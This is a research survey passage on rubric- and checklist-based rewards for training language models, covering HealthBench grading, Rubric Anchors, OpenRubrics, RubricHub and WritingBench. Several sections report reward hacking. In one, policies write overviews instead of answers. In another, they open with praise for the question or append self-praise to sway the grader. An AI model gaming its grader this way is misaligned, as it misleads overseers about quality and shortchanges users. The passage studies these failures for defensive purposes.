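A written rubric might also let a developer use a cheaper grader. Gunjal and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they took 3,027 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each, for instance by removing a warning or adding outdated information. Graders of every size picked the approved answer more often with the rubric, and the smallest gained the most. The pairs were artificial, though. A list of required points is good at catching faults like a missing warning, but two answers from the same policy may differ in less obvious ways.

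Second, they trained policies with four different graders:

| Grader during training | Rating with rubric | Rating without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The rubric raised the result by 4.7 points with the smallest grader and by almost nothing with the 14-billion-parameter one. With rubrics, the smallest Qwen grader also produced a better policy than the two larger ones. The rubric clearly helped a weak grader in this experiment, but four uneven results can't establish how a rubric's value generally relates to grader size.

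### Checklists from the ways a response can fail

Users often combine several requests in one instruction, such as a topic, a length, a tone and a word to include. To train a model to follow all of them, Viswanathan and colleagues took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and gave each one a checklist of yes-or-no questions. In principle, a response is acceptable only if the answer to every question is yes.

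Viswanathan and colleagues tried asking a language model to extract a checklist from the instruction. They worried that such a list would just repeat the instruction, so they also tried starting from responses. Four Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, each answered the instruction. A 72-billion-parameter model then read these answers of varying quality and listed the ways a response could fail. Each possible failure became a question with an importance weight from 0 to 100.

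Viswanathan and colleagues compared failure-based and directly extracted checklists by hand on 50 instructions, and preferred the failure-based one in 56% of cases and the direct one in 38%. The biggest difference was in keeping each question to a single point, where the failure-based lists scored 90 and the direct ones 68. They also judged the failure-based lists more comprehensive, 82 to 74. GPT-4o, which compared checklists for 500 instructions, rated the direct lists more comprehensive but still preferred the failure-based ones overall.

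Training results showed more clearly how the two kinds of checklist compare. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with increasing numbers of constraints, the starting model met every constraint in 71.4% of cases on average. Training with direct checklists raised this to 72.8%, and with failure-based ones to 75.3%. On another test, InFoBench, the two kinds of checklist did equally well.

In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. An overview can touch on every checklist item without doing what the user asked. Viswanathan and colleagues saw this as a sign of reward hacking and added the same criterion, with the maximum weight of 100, to every checklist. It requires the response to address the request directly, without excess or off-topic material, and in a suitable tone.

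### Grader scores, small programs and preference pairs

The same 72-billion-parameter model scored each response on each question from 0 to 100. It did this 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores to reduce random variation. Language models are unreliable at tasks such as counting letters, so the model also wrote a short program whenever code could check a question exactly. The researchers averaged the program's result, either 0 or 100, with the model's score, then took a weighted average across all the questions.

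One example is a request to translate a greeting into Spanish. The checklist has two equally weighted items, whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate. A garbled response with fragments of several languages scored 100 on the program's language check, but the grader with the checklist gave it 0. Under the averaging rule, its total would be about 25, while a correct translation stays above 95. Without a checklist, the same grader gave both responses 100.

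Gunjal and colleagues used their scores as rewards in GRPO, while Viswanathan and colleagues used theirs to build preference pairs. Before training, Viswanathan and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and labeled the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the other "rejected". They then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one without generating new responses during training. DPO uses only the order of the two scores. Because the pairs are fixed in advance, the policy has less opportunity to find and exploit the grader's weaknesses as training changes the policy.

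The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one question. Selecting by the difference in total score worked about as well. Under either rule, keeping only 10% of the pairs made the trained model much worse, so pairs with smaller differences seem to have helped training.

Grading was by far the longest step, taking about four days on eight H100 processors, compared with roughly three hours to train a model. Reducing the number of scores per question from 25 to 5 cut grading time from 92 hours to 40. Results stayed about the same on two of the three benchmarks tested, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

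### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs chosen in several ways. The alternatives included two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the 72-billion-parameter grader with no checklist.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
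| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Grader without checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model obeys constraints. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often its answers to general requests beat those of another model.

Checklist training was the only method that improved on all five benchmarks. The title's claim that checklists are better than reward models holds on the three benchmarks that test constraints. On general requests, the Skywork reward model was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard and far ahead on AlpacaEval, though correcting for length cut its AlpacaEval lead to 4.4 points.

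The comparison with the grader without the checklist is more informative, because the model and the number of scores were the same. Training on the grader's preferences improved the policy on every benchmark in the table when the grader used the checklist, and made it worse on every one when it didn't.

The gains were largest for constraints on content, such as a request to consider how inflation might influence an interest-rate decision. The share of these FollowBench cases with every constraint met rose from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with either reward model lowered it. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists make a policy attend to the full instruction.

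Training on checklist scores produced a better model, even though the scores were worse than the reward models at predicting which of two responses people had marked as better. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test of this ability, checklist scores were right in 88.5% of cases, against 98.1% for Skywork and 97.3% for ArmoRM. On the safety part they were right in only 71.4%, and Viswanathan and colleagues don't propose checklists as a replacement for safety training.

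The method worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B without prior instruction training. Training the model to imitate WildChat conversations gave a FollowBench score of 55.8%, compared with 51.7% for checklists. Removing the code checks raised the checklist score to 55.3%, so these checks did not help in every setting.

### Ten thousand rubrics and a two-stage training run

Huang and colleagues, at Ant Group and Zhejiang University, wanted a model that writes in a more human way and responds to emotion. Their bank of more than 10,000 rubrics was the largest they knew of. People wrote some, language models wrote others, and some came from both. A rubric could apply to a whole dataset, to one type of task or to a single prompt. Each criterion had several score levels rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

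One rubric, for a style called plain narrative, has 1-to-5 scales for voice, ideas and language. Its criteria are calm acceptance, concrete physical detail, short sentences and restrained emotion, and any hint of artificiality counts as a serious failure.

Huang and colleagues wrote rubrics first and then found or generated prompts to match them. They had the starting model answer candidate prompts from a collection of more than 900,000 examples and graded the answers. They removed prompts whose answers scored very high, because the model had little left to learn from them, and prompts whose answers scored very low, because those prompts might be faulty. They trained on only about 5,000 examples.

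Training had two stages because rubrics for one skill could make the model worse at another. A model trained only on creativity and empathy lost 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie, which both test whether a model follows constraints. A model trained only on following instructions lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence. In the final version, the first stage taught instruction following, using programs and fixed rubrics, and the second added creative and social tasks.

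### Vetoes and diminishing returns

A weighted sum was only the starting point for the reward. With a *veto*, failing one critical criterion cancels the points from all the others. Huang and colleagues describe the rule in words. *CARE* (2026), a later method for revising rubrics during training, cites their work and writes a veto as a multiplication:

$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \prod_{i \in V} s_i$$

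Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $V$ is the set of veto criteria, and $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't.

In the chest-pain example from the first section, training made Response 2 more likely even though that response recommended someone else's heart medicine. A veto that sets the reward to 0 for this recommendation changes the three rewards from 0.70, 0.60 and 0 to 0.70, 0 and 0. The advantages become +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so training makes Response 2 less likely.

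The veto also gives Response 2 the same reward as the empty apology, so its good advice about the ambulance no longer counts. If the grader wrongly finds a violation in a good response, the veto removes the entire reward, whereas a weighted sum would only reduce it.

Another rule, *saturation-aware aggregation*, reduces the value of further improvement on a criterion once its score is high. Suppose points above 4 on a 5-point scale count half. Scores of 5 and 2 then total 4.5 + 2 = 6.5, while scores of 4 and 3 total 7. A plain sum would give 7 for both. The policy therefore gains more from raising a low score than from raising one that is already high.

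Huang and colleagues also list rules for handling criteria that reinforce or conflict with each other, and for widening the differences between high scores. They report results for the whole system, so readers can't tell how much any one rule contributed.

### Results of Rubric Anchors

Training raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average over seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following from 65.3 to 70.5. This gain of 5.2 is in points, whereas Gunjal and colleagues reported relative percentages. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, averaged 68.1.

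Much of the gain comes from Judgemark, a benchmark that tests how well a model judges writing. Scores rose by 13.0 points on Judgemark and by an average of 3.9 on the other six benchmarks. The IFEval score fell by 1.9 points. Huang and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained on plain ratings of the same prompts, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from reinforcement learning with any reasonable grader.

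They report that general and reasoning abilities held up, which is roughly true on average. The mean over five mathematics, science and coding tests fell from 73.8 to 73.4. Individual scores changed more. The score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose 4.2 points, while GPQA-Diamond fell 2.7 and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell 4.3. AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so that gain equals little more than one problem.

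Huang and colleagues also show how training changed the model's style. Asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it has no personal experiences and turned the question back to the user. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps in which "My body was a symphony of ache". This is more expressive, but it isn't the plain, restrained prose that the rubric for plain narrative describes. The trek is also invented, and those three criteria don't cover whether a first-person story is true.

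### An early account of reward hacking

In the first training runs, which covered only a few abilities, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. Rewards rose sharply without any real improvement, and further training became useless. Huang and colleagues collected the responses with suspiciously high rewards and looked for patterns.

The resulting defense rubric covers two of them. The first is opening with praise for the user's question, such as "This is a great question." The second is praise for the response itself, such as a closing note saying that it is well structured and follows the latest guidelines. Such a note doesn't help the user but may persuade a grader. The instructions also give examples that should pass, such as calling artificial intelligence an interesting field, which praises the subject rather than the question.

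A response with either pattern received a reward of zero, whatever its other qualities. Huang and colleagues applied this veto in all later stages and report that training became more stable and could run longer. They give no figures for how often the patterns occurred before or after. The veto also catches only patterns that someone has already noticed. The researchers list the exact mechanisms of reward hacking among their open questions.

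### What the 2025 experiments left untested

Two of the three papers compared the same grader with and without written criteria, and in both the criteria led to a better policy. Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO on medical questions, and Viswanathan and colleagues used DPO on everyday instructions, so the benefit probably does not depend on one algorithm or one kind of task. However, both policies had 7 billion parameters, and in the main experiments a more capable model did the grading. Neither paper tested whether criteria still help when the policy is as capable as its grader.

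Each system also used fixed importance weights throughout training. Gunjal and colleagues proposed changing the weights to emphasize correctness first and style or safety later, but did not test this.

Two of the three groups found reward hacking by reading outputs, and each added a rule against what it had seen. None of the three used a separate panel of stronger graders to check whether a rising reward still meant better responses, a question Mahmoud and colleagues took up in 2026. None published human judgments of its trained models either. Huang and colleagues collected some and noticed that standard benchmarks didn't consistently reflect them, but the results they published are benchmark scores.

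## Rubrics written by language models, from September 2025

The model-written rubrics that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues drew on a reference answer as well as the question. From September 2025, other researchers tried giving the rubric-writing model a good response and a bad one, two excellent responses, or a document containing the relevant facts.

### Why a prompt is not enough

A model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone has to guess how the answers will differ. It can list what the user asked for, but it tends to fill out the list with qualities that suit any answer, such as accuracy or clarity, and leaves the grader to decide what counts as accurate. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem rubric drift, in which criteria become generic, include invented requirements, or no longer match what models write.

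Detailed instructions prevent some of this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, have GPT-4.1 write a first rubric from the prompt with the help of eleven tips, several of which include corrected examples:

| Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The grader must know the answer | Mentions the capital city of Canada | Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa |
| The grader would have to search | Names any 2023 Nobel laureate in physics | Names Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz or Anne L'Huillier |
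| One criterion covers two points | Identifies George Washington as the first U.S. president and mentions his two terms | One criterion for the presidency and another for the two terms |

Another tip is that a model should fail about half of the criteria. GPT-4.1 can't check this without seeing responses. In one of the paper's medical examples, two strong answers each failed only one of nine criteria.

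### Comparing a preferred response with a rejected one

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, show the writing model a prompt with one response that was preferred and one that was rejected. The model then works in three steps:

1. It turns every explicit demand in the prompt, such as a word limit, into a *hard rule*.
2. It notes the concrete reasons why the preferred response is better.
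3. It replaces each reason with a *principle* that would apply to any topic.

In an example from the instructions, the preferred response correctly described Zeus as a myth. The model may note this in step 2, but a final criterion that mentions Zeus is invalid. An acceptable criterion might be that the response separates myth from historical fact.

Step 3 keeps the criteria from just describing the preferred response, but it can make them vague again. One prompt asks for a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, and its rubric includes principles such as keeping a consistent tone, which would suit almost any description. The hard rule on length decided which response was better, because one had a single paragraph and the other had several. Two reward models without a rubric preferred the worse response because it was more detailed or vivid.

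Some later methods give the opposite instruction. *QUBRIC* (2026) requires each criterion to contain the specific details a grader needs, and *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) rules out generic dimensions of quality. The better choice probably depends on how the developer will use the rubric. Liu and colleagues use theirs to train a smaller model that writes rubrics for new prompts, which can learn general principles more easily than facts about Zeus. If a rubric is only used to grade responses to the prompt it was written for, specific criteria leave less for the grader to decide.

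### Discarding rubrics that misrank the pair

Liu and colleagues test each finished rubric by showing it to a model that compares the same two responses again. They discard the rubric if the model picks the rejected response. This removes rubrics that reward the wrong things, but it can keep a useless rubric if the model would have picked the right response without it. When the data contain a longer ranked list, they keep a rubric if it leads the model to the right choice for at least half of the pairs, which is the share guessing would get right on average.

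*CDRRM* (2026) uses the same kind of filter. *C2* (2026) instead checks rubrics when they are in use. It trains a verifier to label each rubric helpful or misleading. If the verifier labels a rubric misleading, it judges the responses again without that rubric.

The filter also depends on the preferences being right. For their science and medical prompts, Liu and colleagues had two reward models rank responses from several small language models, and took the best and worst. A rubric that matches these choices may also reproduce the reward models' bias toward length or formatting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics can inherit biases from the models and datasets used to create them.

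They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the resulting data, one to write a rubric from a prompt and one to compare two responses using it. Together, they averaged 70.1 on ten tests of preference judgment, compared with 57.7 for the same base model without this training. Training changed both models, so the 12.4-point gain doesn't show how much the better rubrics contributed.

Another comparison isolates the effect of the rubric better. With rubrics from GPT-4.1-mini, the judge Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 71.3, compared with 64.9 when it judged directly. Nearly half of this gain came from one test of precise instructions, where the score rose from 13.2 to 42.5. On easy chat comparisons, the rubrics lowered the score from 89.6 to 79.6.

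Liu and colleagues then used their pair of models to choose responses for DPO, starting from the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Viswanathan and colleagues had trained with checklists. Instruction-following results were similar to those from checklists, about a point higher on IFEval and a point lower on InFoBench. On AlpacaEval, the new method scored 47.0, compared with 36.2 for checklists and 44.8 for Skywork, but after a correction for length it was nearly level with Skywork (41.3 and 41.5). On HealthBench, training raised the model's score only from 21.6 to 23.8.

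### Why errors among the best answers matter most

Zhang and colleagues derive criteria by comparing two strong responses. A bad response usually differs from a good one in obvious ways, so comparing those yields criteria that a trained policy may soon meet. They base their choice on a mathematical argument about what a policy learns from a faulty reward.

Suppose training maximizes the reward $r$ minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best possible policy is then

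$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The exponential concentrates the policy on high-reward responses. Zhang and colleagues express true quality on a scale from 0 to 1 on which the starting model's responses are evenly spread, much like percentiles. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward matches true quality, the top tenth of these responses makes up 63% of what the trained policy writes, and the bottom half makes up less than 1%.

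Now suppose that the reward puts some responses in the wrong order. Let $g(u)$ be the true quality of a response with measured reward $u$. The trained policy's average true quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

For the starting model, the average is 0.50. The formula gives these averages after training:

| How the reward ranks responses | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
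|---|---|---|
| All in the correct order | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Worse half in reverse order | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Better half in reverse order | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Mistakes do almost all of their damage in the better half of responses, because the trained policy rarely writes the worse ones. The damage grows as a weaker penalty lets the policy optimize the reward further, and with β at 0.01, almost all of the benefit of training is gone. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a reward with only the top 10% in the right order soon comes close to the best possible result.

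The derivation assumes that a faulty reward only reorders responses, but a coarse rubric more often gives them the same score. Ties do less harm than a reversed order, because training could still raise average quality to 0.75, but no higher, if the better half of the responses all tied for the highest reward.

### Refining a rubric with strong responses

The starting model rarely produces excellent responses, so examples of them have to come from stronger models. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary reward models trained on such examples, with poor results. On medical prompts, a policy trained with a reward model built from Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses won 22.4% of comparisons against Qwen3-8B, while one built from the starting model's own responses won 26.8%. The researchers suspect that a reward model learns superficial features of the stronger model's writing, features that rubric criteria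 can leave out.

Their procedure starts with a pool of responses from strong models and the rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt. In each round:

1. A grader scores every response in the pool with the current rubric.
2. GPT-4.1 receives the two highest-scoring responses and looks for differences that matter.
3. It adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria so that the rubric can tell the two apart.

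GPT-4.1 compares the responses without a label showing which is better, so the new criteria depend on its own judgment of what matters. *OpenRubrics* uses such a preference label to guide the comparison.

One prompt describes a girl with repeated pain near the inner corner of her eye who now has chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two responses correctly diagnosed a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, a large vein behind the eyes, and both earned 18 of 20 points on the first rubric. GPT-4.1 then added a 2-point criterion for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response did. After this and other changes, the two responses scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

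Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 prompts from each dataset, using different versions of the rubrics. Win rates are against Qwen3-8B, which had already had further training:

| Rubric | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, medical prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| One pair, weaker model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 29.1% |
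| One pair, stronger model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Four pairs, stronger model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Four pairs, 16 models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The weaker model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger one was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two one-pair rows had the same amount of revision, so comparing them shows the effect of response quality. Refinement was necessary to beat supervised fine-tuning, which reached 35.9%, 25.8% and 30.0%.

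GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won, so a policy could gain by learning GPT-4.1's preferences. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both roles to avoid disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge. HealthBench is a more independent test because physicians wrote its criteria, and the best version gained 5 points there over the prompt-only rubric. The general prompts exclude creative writing, where responses can be good in many ways.

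The refined rubrics also stayed useful for longer. In extended medical training, the win rate of policies trained with the prompt-only rubric or a single round of refinement fell sharply after about 60 steps, even though the reward kept rising. With four rounds of refinement and varied responses, the decline began after about 160 steps. Refinement therefore delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. This revision happens before training, though some later systems keep rewriting rubrics while the policy learns.

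### RubricHub: merging rubrics and making them harder

Li, Zhao and colleagues combined several of these repairs to write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. They did this in three stages.

In response-grounded generation, the model that writes the rubric receives the prompt and a reference response. It is instructed to write 3 to 25 criteria, each covering one point that a grader can verify in the text, with weights up to 10.

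Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write rubrics separately, because a single model may overlook valid ways of answering. A model then combines their criteria, merging two only if they mean exactly the same thing. For example, it merges "Check if power is on" with "Verify device is powered up", but keeps a check that code compiles separate from a check that it compiles without warnings.

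In **difficulty evolution**, a model compares two high-scoring responses and adds stricter criteria that only the better one should meet. For example, if the merged rubric requires a program to be correct, the model might add a requirement that it handle a particular edge case in time proportional to the length of the input. The original criteria stay in the rubric.

Medicine and science each supply 27.1% of the prompts, instruction following 20.9%, writing 15.9% and chat the remaining 9%. Li, Zhao and colleagues removed examples with abnormal lengths or formatting errors. Medical and writing rubrics contain more than 30 criteria on average. In one medical prompt, a patient's foot turns red when it touches the floor after ankle surgery. The rubric gives 10 points for explaining the effect of gravity and surgery on blood flow, 10 for listing warning signs that need urgent care, and 5 for saying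 that physical therapy will help.

The rubrics are hard enough to leave room for improvement. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than those trained here, earned only about 60% of the points.

Li, Zhao and colleagues first used the rubrics to choose examples for imitation. GPT-5.1 wrote six responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one if it earned more than 60% of the points. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 30,000 such examples and then used the rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

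| Training | HealthBench | WritingBench | GPQA-Diamond | Arena-Hard V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 5.2 |
| Imitation | 44.4 | 72.3 | 45.8 | 34.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.2 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Both | 69.3 | 79.4 | 58.5 | 74.4 |

The HealthBench score of 69.3 is above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5. On GPQA-Diamond, however, GPT-5 scored 85.7 and the trained model 58.5, so the smaller model hadn't become more capable than GPT-5 in general. The researchers ran reinforcement learning separately for each of the five domains, so the scores in one row don't all come from the same model. Other researchers later used RubricHub data to study reward hacking.

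### How much each stage of RubricHub helped

To compare rubrics directly, Li, Zhao and colleagues took the medical questions of Gunjal and colleagues and replaced their rubrics with new ones. The HealthBench score of the trained policy rose from 47.7 to 62.1. Adding the stages one at a time on their own medical data gave smaller gains:

| Rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone, no special procedure | 60.9 | 71.7 |
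| With principles and a reference response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With merging | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The procedure added 5.3 points on HealthBench. Rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote without it led to a score of 60.9, so much of the improvement over the older rubrics, which GPT-4o wrote, may come from using a newer model to write them.

Adding penalties for mistakes to the positive criteria used in training lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the grader, which judges negative criteria less accurately. Gunjal and colleagues had also found no benefit from pitfall criteria.

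### Splitting criteria without counting them twice

When a criterion covers several points, the grader has to pass or fail a partly correct response as a whole. For example, a response that names Washington as the first president but doesn't mention that he served two terms fails the criterion and earns no points. If the criterion is split in two and each new criterion gets half the original weight, the response earns half the points. If each kept the full weight, the topic would count twice as much.

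Splitting can also produce overlapping criteria. In the refined rubric for the girl with the blood clot, one 3-point criterion requires the correct diagnosis and another requires the response to avoid an incorrect one. A response that names the wrong disease fails both and loses 6 of 27 points, or 22%. With only one 3-point criterion for the diagnosis, it would lose 3 of 24, or 12.5%. RubricHub's cautious merging can also count one failure twice, because code that doesn't compile also fails the check for compiling without warnings.

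Shen and colleagues (2026) address both problems. They split coarse criteria into parts, and can split a part again if it is still too broad. They also use correlation-aware weights, because an ordinary weighted sum counts much the same quality twice when two criteria nearly always get the same verdict. In the diagnosis example, giving each of the two criteria 1.5 points instead of 3 would bring the loss back to 12.5%.

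### Taking criteria from a source document

*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a web page or PDF rather than from a comparison of responses, which doesn't help if neither response contains the right facts. A model discards documents that are vague or purely opinion, then identifies the topic and up to three possible audiences for each of the rest. The same medical article might lead to different questions for a doctor and a family caregiver. Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes a question, an answer based on the document, and a rubric with positive and negative points, all in a single step.

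Simple questions get 4 to 6 criteria and complex ones 10 to 15. For a question about cold sores, a response earns 10 points for identifying the virus HSV-1 and 8 for environmental triggers. It loses 10 for not mentioning the distinction between arginine and lysine, two amino acids. Penalizing this omission works much like rewarding a response for including the distinction.

A second model checks that the question makes sense without the document, that it doesn't reveal its answer, and that the answer agrees with the document. Further checks cover the weights and the number of criteria. These checks catch claims that the document doesn't support, but they wouldn't catch a mistake in the document. The process produced 101,847 examples across ten domains. About a quarter of the criteria are negative.

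Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 52.7 on seven benchmarks after training with these rubrics, compared with 49.7 after imitating the reference answers. But the rubrics look less useful when Li, Bao and colleagues keep the questions and change only the reward:

| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 44.4 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 49.5 |
| Same general rubric for every question | 46.0 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
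| Similarity to the reference answer | 50.1 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 |
| Question-specific rubric | 41.5 | 38.2 | 54.9 | 52.7 |

The question-specific rubrics gave the worst result on HealthBench, almost 9 points below a comparison with the reference answer. They lead on average only because of IFEval. Without that benchmark, the four averages lie between 52.1 and 52.8, and the general rubric has the highest. The HealthBench result conflicts with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a generic rubric was worse on medical questions. One possible explanation is that criteria tied to a particular document penalize good answers that make different points.

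*Training AI Co-Scientists* (2025) extracts criteria from research papers and has human experts test the result, whereas the evidence for ARES comes from benchmarks.

### Training a model to write rubrics

Developers who need a rubric for every new prompt can use a small rubric-writing model, such as the one in *OpenRubrics*, instead of paying for a commercial model each time. *C2* trains its rubric writer with DPO on pairs of rubrics, one chosen and one rejected. Rubric-ARM combines a trained rubric writer with a judge that compares two responses.

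But a good criterion doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a prompt that requires at least 15 uses of the letter *p*. Rubric-ARM and the paper's own system, ReVeR, wrote nearly identical criteria for this rule. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and chose the correct response in all six runs, while Rubric-ARM's judge read the text and chose the wrong one every time.

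### How researchers measure rubric quality

The most common measure is *ranking accuracy*, the share of response pairs in which the rubric gives the better response a higher score. The result depends on how researchers treat ties, which Zhang and colleagues count as errors. Their prompt-only rubrics correctly ranked 66.2% of pairs from the weak starting model but only 40.3% of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Because ties count as errors, the second figure doesn't mean that the rubrics did worse than random guessing.

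*Rubricon* (2026) instead excludes every comparison whose two scores differ by 0.10 or less. This keeps between 46% and 62% of the 3,441 comparisons, depending on the method. Each method is therefore evaluated on a different set of pairs, and the hardest cases can be left out for a method that often gives both responses similar scores.

Ranking accuracy can also depend on style. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) pairs a short, better answer with a worse one that is short, longer, or longer and formatted. Accuracy generally falls when the worse answer is longer or formatted, especially for chat and safety prompts. The method reduces this problem by letting the model that writes the rubrics compare alternative responses.

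A rubric's *discrimination* is how well it separates responses of different quality. Li, Zhao and colleagues measure it by checking that stronger models score higher and that even the best score well below the maximum. *Support Vector Rubrics* uses a more demanding test: whether the rubric can tell a good response from a version that a model has rewritten to be worse in at least one important way but still plausible. Widely spread scores don't show that a rubric discriminates well, because it could be separating responses by something irrelevant.

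A third approach compares generated criteria with those that experts wrote for the same prompt. The two often differ greatly in number, as the averages in *Rubricon* show:

| Dataset | Criteria per expert rubric | Criteria per generated rubric, by method |
|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | 30.5 | 11.8 to 41.9 |
| ACE | 7.4 | 9.3 to 26.7 |
| PRBench | 16.6 | 9.3 to 38.8 |
| HealthBench | 14.7 | 7.9 to 24.1 |

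A longer rubric is more likely to include any given expert criterion, but it may also include many points the experts didn't consider important. A fair comparison has to count both the matches and the extra points. Experts can leave out valid criteria, so a difference from their list isn't always a fault.

None of these measures shows directly whether a rubric will train a good policy. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* found that agreement with expert rubrics, ranking accuracy and practical usefulness are distinct properties, and recommends measuring each separately. In Zhang and colleagues' results, for example, rubrics refined with four pairs from a single strong model ranked strong responses correctly slightly more often than rubrics refined with responses from 16 models (49.2% of cases against 47.9%), but the second set trained the better policy on every test.

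## Rubrics for creative writing and chat, 2025 and 2026

A medical rubric can draw on facts that most doctors accept, such as the right dose of a medicine, but a rubric for poems or stories has no equivalent facts to draw on. Poems and stories can be good in very different ways, readers disagree about which ones are good, and a dull text can have every feature a rubric lists.

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chat training in which a user asks for a poem about a girl who doesn't give the speaker butterflies, because butterflies leave and the speaker's feelings for her will last. The left column lists, in shortened form, the criteria a language model wrote for this prompt. The right column lists criteria that a reader who likes understatement might write instead.

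| Criteria used in training | Criteria for an understated poem |
|---|---|
| It is an original poem, not prose, advice or moralizing (3 points) | It stays within one ordinary scene |
| It clearly states the contrast between butterflies that leave and feelings that stay (3 points) | It never states the feeling, which the reader infers from what people do |
| Imagery, metaphor, rhythm or rhyme make it lyrical, not generic or awkward (2 points) | It contains no stock romantic images |
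| Its tone is sincere, affectionate and romantic, in the first person (2 points) | It ends without summing up |

A rhyming couplet that compares love to an old oak tree and ends with "here to stay" could earn most of the points under the left-hand rubric. A poem in which the speaker scrapes the ice off her windshield for the tenth winter could meet every criterion on the right, yet lose 3 points on the left for never stating the contrast. The left-hand rubric has a criterion against generic poems, but the grader has to decide what counts as generic, and readers are likely to disagree about that.

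### WritingBench's criteria and its agreement with people

Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) argue in *WritingBench* that fixed criteria can't cover the range of writing people ask models for. In their benchmark, a language model writes five criteria for each prompt, each with a description of what different scores mean. A grader scores a response from 1 to 10 on each criterion and averages the five scores. The first version had 1,239 prompts for writing such as legal documents, financial reports and fiction.

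To test this method, five annotators with a background in linguistics compared two responses to each of 300 prompts. They chose the better one or called them equal. The table shows how often two language models agreed with the annotators when using different criteria:

| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every prompt | 69% | 65% |
| Written by experts for each domain | 40% | 59% |
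| Written by a model for each prompt | 79% | 87% |

Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter grader, which agreed with the annotators 83% of the time when it used the prompt-specific criteria. The poor result for the domain criteria suggests that a more specialized rubric can do harm if it specializes in the wrong thing, as a rubric for literature in general might when used to grade a sonnet.

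These figures are weaker evidence about fiction than they seem, because only about a fifth of the benchmark's prompts belong to literature and art. The two responses in each pair also came from different models, picked at random, so some pairs probably differed widely in quality, whereas a grader used in training has to separate several responses from the same model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' own narrative preferences affect their choices when both responses are reasonable, and that no scoring method can match every user's taste.

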